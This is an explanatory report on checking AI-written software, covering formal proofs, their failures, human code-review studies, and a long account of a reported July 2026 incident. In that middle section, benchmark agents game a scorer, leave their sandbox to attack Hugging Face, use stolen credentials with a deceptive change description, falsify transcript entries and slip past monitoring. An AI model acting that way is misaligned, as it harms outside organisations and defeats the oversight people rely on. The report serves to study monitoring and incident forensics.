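AI models can greatly reduce the work of proving properties of small, well-defined code. ImperialViolet describes writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean and asking several models to prove four properties of a table the decompressor builds, including that the table had the right size and that every entry led to another valid entry. The models finished in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished decompressor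 was ten times slower than the standard one. An attempt to prove fast machine code equivalent to Lean code worked only for tiny functions.

AI-assisted proofs have also reached production cryptography. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for two algorithms used in preview builds of Windows. One is ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist attacks by quantum computers. AI agents write and repair the proofs while people concentrate on the specifications. Microsoft says this dramatically speeds up work that used to take specialists months, but gives no figures. AppleInsider reports that Apple also turned to proofs for its new encryption code after tests failed to catch flaws.

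Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe a similar process in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, using AI provers from two outside companies. Their own company ran into limits in the tools that translate Rust into Lean. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, these tools handle only part of Rust.

Proofs about systems like seL4 remain harder for AI models to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gives an example in which two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused the specialised command needed to prove it. The example dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

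Proofs also need maintenance. Quentin Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a proof about secure buffer copying that he wrote seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Repairing it would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. (Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells proof tools.)

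### What people still have to trust

A valid proof can fail to make software safe if any of these is wrong:

- the specification, including its conditions on the input
- the proof checker and any axioms the proof relies on
- the compiler, and any tool that translates the code into a mathematical model
- the hardware, and the description of it that the proof uses
- unproved code around the proved part, including system libraries

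Lean's proof checker, the kernel, is a few thousand lines long, which is short enough for a person to audit. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels that other programmers have written in Rust and in Lean itself. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Mathematicians relied on machine checking in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library had certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been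 formally proved never to accept a wrong proof. They also exported the proof to an inert format so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. This is good evidence that people can trust a proof they can't read. It is weaker evidence about software, because mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis means long before anyone proved it.

A smaller episode shows that trust in a proof can depend on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean can work out a result by following its logical rules or, faster, by compiling the code and running it. The two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a single byte at an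 extremely distant position, the function returned nothing under the logical rules, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used the two methods to prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The false proof used an option called `native_decide`, which tells Lean to accept the results of compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean shows the use of this option as an extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. Whoever reads the specification must therefore also read the list of axioms, because an AI system could otherwise "prove" almost anything by assuming something false.

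### Testing a compression library proved correct in Lean

In an experiment at the organisation that develops Lean, AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the rewrite correct, with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new library, called lean-zip, is that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. The first version of the theorem applied only to data under one gigabyte.

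kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of attacks on the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was proved and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs.

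One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. An archive includes a figure for the size of its compressed data, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The more serious bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest number the type can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes of the file's data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. lean-zip would have this vulnerability even if all the proofs about it were valid, because they rest on the assumption that the runtime works.

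Both failures began with the same unchecked size in the archive. If the agents had proved that the archive reader never accepts a size larger than the file, neither malicious archive would have worked, although other programs could still have triggered the runtime bug. The results therefore support both sides, because the proved code held up extremely well but an attacker could still break the program through code that hadn't been proved.

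### Faults in verified cryptographic libraries

A dispute over two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen was more damaging, because some of the errors were in the specifications and proofs. Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specification and proof code. The table lists those four and one of the nine.

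| Error | What was at fault | Did the running code have the error? |
|---|---|---|
| A message counter returns to zero, so attackers may be able to forge messages | Unproved code | Yes |
| ML-KEM decompression uses the wrong constant | Specification | No |
| ML-KEM encryption omits a conversion step | Specification | No |
| Numbers of 12 bits supposedly fit in 1 bit | Proof, which nobody had checked | No |
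| A description of a processor's multiplication is false | Specification of the hardware, which proofs took as an axiom | None reported |

*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, explains the decompression error, referring to Cryspen as CE Labs. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing. Compression in ML-KEM divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of bits in the compressed value, so it should add 2^(*d* − 1). The specification added 1,664 in both places. With *d* = 1, it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

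Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong formula. But the code used the right formula, so no valid proof could have shown a match, and trying to finish the proof would have exposed the error. The build system had been accepting the relevant module without checking it.

The false claim about 12-bit numbers went undetected for a similar reason. The checker should have rejected it, but the default build skipped slow proofs, and the project's documentation still listed the module as fully verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) writes that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that included the slow proofs. Symbolic Software is not a neutral source, since the two companies had already fallen out over earlier findings,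 but anyone can check its arithmetic.

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote his post in reply to those earlier findings. He said that no bugs had yet been found in the verified code, and that errors in such projects are usually in unproved parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code. His longer experience with HACL*, an earlier verified library used in Firefox and Linux, mostly supports this. In nine years, the HACL* team found errors in its specifications only twice, but both times it had to change the code as well as the proofs. A specification error that also affects the code is more dangerous than the errors in ML-KEM, because the proof succeeds without any warning.

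### Whether a specification is easier to check than the code

The case for machine-checked proofs depends on people being able to recognise a bad specification. Supporters tend to make a slightly different claim, that specifications are relatively easy to write. Kleppmann writes that they are much easier to write than proofs, and de Moura that they are easier to write than optimised code. Both are probably right, but neither comparison shows that readers will notice an error in a specification they didn't write, especially one written by an AI model.

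SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, provides the best evidence that readers can check a specification against the standard. The official ML-KEM standard describes one of its main steps as three nested loops, and Microsoft's specification has the same three loops, so a reviewer can compare them line by line. The code that runs is much harder to read because it chooses between versions for different processors. The specification is also a program, which Microsoft runs on official test data to catch mistakes in copying the standard. This kind of test would probably have caught Cryspen's wrong constant.

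De Moura suggests a similar method for code that has no published standard. A person and an AI system write a slow, simple program together. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. People don't need to review the optimisations, but any mistake in the simple program's security rules carries over to the fast one.

Cryspen's constant is evidence on the other side. It was one number in a short formula that an expert wrote in a public file, and it was wrong from August 2024 until Symbolic Software reported it in February 2026.

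Short specifications can also mislead by leaving things out. The lean-zip theorem is only a few lines long, and almost anyone can understand that decompression should undo compression. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can send a file made by hand. A reader needs to know a good deal about compression and security to notice these gaps.

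People will also want AI systems to write the specifications. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave seven open models 11 problems in plain language. Without further guidance, the best model produced code that passed Dafny's checks on 6 problems within five attempts, and five models solved none. Stronger models would do better, but a pass shows only that the code matches the model's own specification. Kleppmann considers errors in translating plain language into specifications a manageable risk. Bertrand Meyer, who also wants proofs for AI-written code, ranks working out what a program should do among the hardest parts of software engineering (*AI for software engineering*, 2025).

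The claim is therefore strongest for code like ML-KEM, where experts already agree on the right behaviour and the code is complicated mainly because it has to be fast. It is much weaker for a browser or a company's internal website, where the rules themselves are complicated and a complete specification might be as hard to read as the program.

### Security properties that resist specification

Timing leaks are easy to define in a mathematical model but hard to rule out on a real machine. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library that passes every test but contains a branch that depends on the secret key. A proof of constant timing would expose it, though he adds that such proofs need special languages for reasoning about low-level behaviour. Even then, a compiler can add such branches to code that had none. Bhargavan says Cryspen offers no formal guarantee against timing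 leaks in its compiled programs.

Permissions raise a different problem, because a rule can be specified precisely and still be the wrong rule. De Moura accepts that specifications for systems such as voting machines express values as well as logic, but argues that a public specification at least lets people see and dispute those values.

Other properties are easy to state once somebody has thought of them. A specification for lean-zip's archive reader could have limited how much memory a small file can take up, but nobody wrote one. Cade Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Attackers look for the problems that designers missed.

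An agent's conduct on a network is harder still to verify. A small program, itself proved correct, could stop the agent from connecting to any address outside an approved list. But an agent that stays on the list can still delete a hospital's records or crash a machine that other systems depend on. Under the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proving that the agent does no such harm would require a world model that covers every relevant effect of its actions. For a live network, the model would have to describe machines the agent has not yet discovered and predict how the people who run them will respond.

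## The case that people can no longer follow what agents do

Tests and proofs check what an agent produces, but checking how it behaved usually requires someone to read its transcript. A person can read the whole transcript of one agent that works for an hour. The most pessimistic position is that nobody can read the transcripts of many agents that work for days, so anyone who wants to know what they did has to trust other AI systems to read them. The main evidence is an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the effort to reconstruct it afterwards.

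### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work in isolation.

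Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

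By then the agents could calculate the correct flags without exploiting anything. They didn't submit those flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer didn't review transcripts, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks. A check of the result alone would have passed an agent that solved its task, one that calculated the flag, and one that also broke into another company over the weekend.

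### How three people investigated 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

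They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many were millions of tokens long, where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, the set would contain roughly a billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read it once.

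The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, the model went through every transcript and listed the relevant entries, explaining each one and rating its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up their context and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set of transcripts. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, far more than most outside reviewers could spend.

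The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the three investigators to read carefully. The investigators had no time to make much use of the final results from three of the twelve sweeps. They read many of the board's messages themselves, along with passages from many transcripts. An analysis agent had usually picked those passages, though some were chosen at random.

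The investigators could check some of the work against known answers. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators had an agent write a program to estimate when each action took place from the moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the program, they hid known times one at a time and compared each with the program's estimate. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

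Other results had much less support. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of the AI sweeps, which counted agents that looked for Hugging Face credentials as well as those that broke into its servers. The evidence about motives comes from an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts (an agent could have several motives). The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications carefully.

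### Errors the analysis tools made

Some errors were ordinary research mistakes that took the investigators a while to notice. While preparing an early figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims were wrong. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.

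Errors of judgement are harder to catch because a summary can contain them without stating anything false. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents on the board, most of which were also attacking Hugging Face.

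Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They suspect that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' motives or exaggerate how impressive the agents' teamwork was. A second review by the same model can't correct a bias it shares with the first.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were asking a model to report on what other copies of itself had done. They never caught it lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed. This is a serious weakness in a check that isn't supposed to rely on the AI system's own account. Using a model from another company might have reduced the problem, although it could have made many of the same mistakes.

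The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Together, these statements support the pessimistic position, because the people who would have made fewer errors didn't have enough time to do the work themselves.

### What emerged only on the last visit

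OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single visit. The two that followed changed the findings considerably.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but doubts about how well they had coordinated |
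| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A history of the agents' joint projects and evidence of falsified transcripts |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the set was far from complete. When the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them, they found only three authors in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, so a report published after the second visit would have missed most of it.

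With more transcripts, the investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The word PHASEONE appeared throughout the messages, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they discovered that it was an agent's name. The agent who usually used it had sent hundreds of assignments to others and organised much of the work on deceiving the scorer. Until that visit, the investigators had not known that one of the main organisers existed.

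Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know why. They decoded 4,489 of the files that agents had exchanged but ran or inspected far fewer.

### What a transcript can prove

About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. An early AI search for deception missed them, and the later search that found them missed several known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

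Reviewers usually treat a transcript as a neutral record of what happened on the machine. If an entry has been falsified, even a reviewer who reads every word may come away with a false account. Careful reading can't correct this, but the reviewer can compare the entry with a log kept on another system that the agent couldn't change.

The written reasoning was more reliable. A search for agents planning to disguise their thoughts found none, and many openly discussed their intention to deceive the scorer. An expert could therefore reasonably rely on the transcript for what a model wrote, while checking other sources to confirm what its commands did.

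All the falsified entries the investigators found were obvious tests. They found no half-successful attempts to hide tracks, which they argue other agents would probably have left if some had gone on to hide theirs completely. The inference is sensible, but it can't rule out a falsification good enough to leave no sign.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day in August, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI hadn't noticed the alterations. An outside expert would need to know which explanation is correct before relying on either record.

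Transcripts can also be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. Most transcripts in the final set lacked a little of the agent's activity, often because its software environment had reset, and some ended too early. To measure the gaps, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search for their senders. It found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. The investigators estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board.

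That is enough to describe the attack, but showing that no agent did something worse would also require the missing part. A transcript entry that matches a server's log can prove that an agent broke in, but no number of harmless entries can prove that every agent stayed within its limits, just as no number of passed tests can prove that a patch is correct.

### What ordinary forensics established

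Those who reject the pessimistic position can point out that the investigators did find out what happened. The investigators traced how the message board began, how agents divided up the work and how one discovery led to the next, and they gave at least preliminary answers to all seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI.

The agents reasoned in ordinary language, which helped. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People can understand such reasoning without an AI summary, but only as long as models keep writing it in readable form. The messages between agents were much harder to follow. They packed names, times and technical terms into a single string, and readers often needed to know what both agents had been doing to understand them.

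Investigators could also compare the transcripts with records from other companies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company hadn't identified whose it was.

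*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, then matched them with logs from its own servers. The matching matters more as evidence because the agents fully controlled parts of the outside machine and might have altered its logs.

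This work depended on AI as well. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, Hugging Face's analysis agents reviewed the actions in hours rather than days. Commercial models refused to help because their safety controls treated the real attack data as dangerous, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run itself. It also used GLM to decipher most of the encrypted material the agents had left behind. Still, it is much easier for a person to check a deciphered command against a server log than to check an AI model's opinion about an agent's motives.

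Attributing the attack required very little interpretation. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's software service and the same storage account. People could tell from these matches, without reading a chain of thought, that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

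OpenAI's report also says that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The separate accounts agree closely on the main events. Wijk and colleagues estimated from the transcripts that agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July and first ran a command there at around 16:00. OpenAI's timeline gives 04:38 and 16:07. The accounts aren't fully independent, because the investigators used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, but they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

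The two accounts agree less on details. Both describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials online at about 09:40 on 10 July and posted them to the board, but Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14. OpenAI also presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more. Server logs could settle the number of credentials but not why the agents attacked, and the agents often seem to have had both aims.

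The claim that people can't follow what agents do is therefore too strong for this attack. People established who did it, how the agents got in and much of what they took. But people still depended heavily on AI analysis that they could only partly check, both to identify motives and to be assured that nothing important was missing.

### What someone could have checked at the time

All of this came weeks after the attack, and an expert watching the agents live would have had a much harder job. From the first message on the main board to the end of 13 July, the agents sent a message or file about every six seconds on average. Someone who read the board around the clock would still have lacked the transcripts needed to understand it.

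But she wouldn't have needed to understand everything to know that something was wrong. The agents weren't supposed to reach the public internet or communicate with one another, so one confirmed connection to Hugging Face would have justified stopping the test. A network log can show such a connection even if no one knows why the agent made it.

OpenAI's staff had seen clear signs beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call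 advised that there was no need to stop the test.

That decision weakens the pessimistic case, because people had understood enough of the agents' conduct to intervene, though they misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. After an outage, the company rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. OpenAI's next important alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and it concerned other activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

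OpenAI now plans to have AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of all its agents that can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. Staff paged about the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, more than 11 hours passed between the first data leak from Hugging Face's server and the first command agents ran there, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

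OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it already knew what to look for. It published no false-alarm rate with the claim. If monitors raised alerts constantly, staff might start to dismiss them, as responders dismissed a real alert in June.

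A live monitor can give people good reason to stop agents, but much weaker reason to let them continue. When the responders let the test continue in June, they knew about the message board and the network probing, but not that agents had taken administrator control of the software service the day before. OpenAI's staff discovered this on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and it had stopped working.

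## How well people find security flaws, alone and with AI help

Code reviewers can look at a security problem and let it through, as OpenAI's responders did in June. How often this happens is the first of the three questions that divide the five positions. Researchers have measured it by planting flaws in code and counting the reviewers who notice them, but nearly all their participants have been ordinary software developers. They have rarely tested senior security experts, whose detection rate matters most to the case for expert judgement.

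### What reviewers notice when nobody mentions security

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 146 participants. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one vulnerability and one ordinary bug. The researchers didn't reveal that the study was about security.

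For 80 participants, the vulnerability was SQL injection, a textbook example. The program pasted an employee number directly into a database command, so someone could change what the command did by entering carefully chosen text instead. Of the 80, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 participants reviewed code that didn't check the range of a number, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 of them (21%) found this flaw, which is much like the length of −1 that got past the faulty buffer patch.

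About half of each group found the ordinary bug, so the second group probably wasn't less careful. SQL injection looks familiar to reviewers, but they have to work out what an attacker could do with a negative number.

The researchers then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, still missed the vulnerability. Eight of them said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

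Reviewers of real code don't know in advance that a flaw is there. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a more realistic kind of help with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Some received no special instructions, and the rest were just told to look for security problems. The code change they reviewed had two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive user information to a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

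| Planted flaw | Found without any mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Sensitive information in a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 figures in the last column include everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second look. The 2022 figures compare separate groups that researchers formed at random.

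In 2022, Braz and colleagues also gave some of the instructed participants a security checklist. It made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the two flaws in the change. A checklist can direct reviewers to the right line, but they still have to recognise what is wrong with it. One participant with a checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice because they didn't know how weak it was.

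The detection rate across both flaws rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times as high, which is a large improvement for a single sentence of instruction. The paper's main claim is that instructed participants were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds rather than detection rates.

Many participants had evidently been looking for things other than security flaws. One said they had focused on the code's structure and readability, and another assumed that someone would assess security separately. This fits the findings of Braz and Bacchelli (2022), who interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. Most didn't immediately mention security when they described what they focus on in a review.

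The participants had little at stake because their only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. A developer who would have to answer for a breach might try harder. But even the instructed groups in 2022 found only around half of the flaws. That is closer to the 40% at which tests and machine review look attractive than to the 90% that would strongly favour human judgement. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 changes are flawed, 8.1% of the approved changes would be flawed if reviewers caught 21% of the flawed ones, and 4.2% if they caught 61%.

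### How far the results apply to experts

These experiments arguably leave out what makes an expert useful, which is familiarity with the code. Braz and colleagues deliberately used code that didn't come from any existing project, so that no participant would already know it. This made the comparison between participants fair, but maintainers like Stenberg rely on knowing their code.

General experience doesn't seem to be enough to make someone good at finding security flaws. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored well partly because they reported more flaws overall. In the 2021 experiment, years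 of professional experience made no significant difference either. Participants did better if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities when they wrote it.

More specific experience may help. The only person in the 2022 uninstructed group who noticed the sensitive information in the log worked at a bank, which sent its staff warning emails about this kind of mistake. A single case proves little, but professional auditors have seen far more kinds of flaw than most developers and might recognise them in the same way.

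Real audits can't show how large that advantage is, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. When a Trail of Bits engineer reported 22 issues in curl, the maintainers could judge which were genuine, but not what share of curl's vulnerabilities the engineer had found. The 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 show that its maintainers had missed many flaws, but not how many others they had caught before release.

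A project can also raise its detection rate by adding reviewers. If reviewers' errors were independent, catching 90% of flaws would take ten people who each find 21%, but only three who each find 61%. In practice it would take more, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

When an AI assistant writes code, the first person to review it is usually the developer who asked for it. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had one to five years of experience, and none had a security role. They chose from tasks such as building a feature for updating user profiles or fixing a file-upload function that mixed up users' files.

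Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One read the code for updating profiles and saw that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and the reply included a risk he hadn't considered: attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. None of the 14 had mentioned security in their first request to the model, even though they had just discussed it in an interview.

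The sessions are better evidence about people's habits than about how often they detect flaws. They suggest that people seldom check AI-written code for security unless something prompts them to. Two out of 14 isn't a detection rate, because the researchers didn't plant a fixed set of flaws and the model could write different code for each person. The researchers also had no comparison group working without AI, and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his real job.

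Developers may write insecure code even when they know it will be checked for security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They told the developers in advance that the code would be evaluated for security, but nobody produced a fully secure program.

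In one of the tasks, the program had to make an encrypted connection to a server. None of the 44 programs checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could have impersonated the server. Yet when the researchers asked participants whether they had solved the task securely, only 3 of the 22 who had worked without Copilot and 1 of the 22 who had used it said they had not. (Some of the others may have been unsure, since they answered on a five-point scale.)

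Copilot, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, could have helped more if participants had asked it to. The researchers later told it to review and improve the code from 38 of the participants' sessions. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify one, and 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name. But it never mentioned several of the flaws in the other task. One participant who did ask Copilot for a security review received sensible recommendations but finished the task without following them.

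In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. The participants wrote part of a web application with either the free version of Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The three groups' code didn't differ significantly in security, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

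This trial measures how well developers write code more than how well they review it, because it can't distinguish developers who catch Gemini's mistakes from those who avoid them by writing the code themselves. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, earlier trials with other assistants had conflicting results on whether AI makes people's code more or less secure.

### What AI help adds to a human reviewer

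An early OpenAI experiment tested code review directly, though mostly with ordinary bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out errors in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python code. Other contractors reviewed the code, either alone or starting from a draft review by CriticGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

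CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer problems that didn't exist.

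In one of the paper's examples, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could use another folder whose name starts the same way. Human maintainers have missed this flaw too, and the developers of plexus-utils took more than nine years to fix it.

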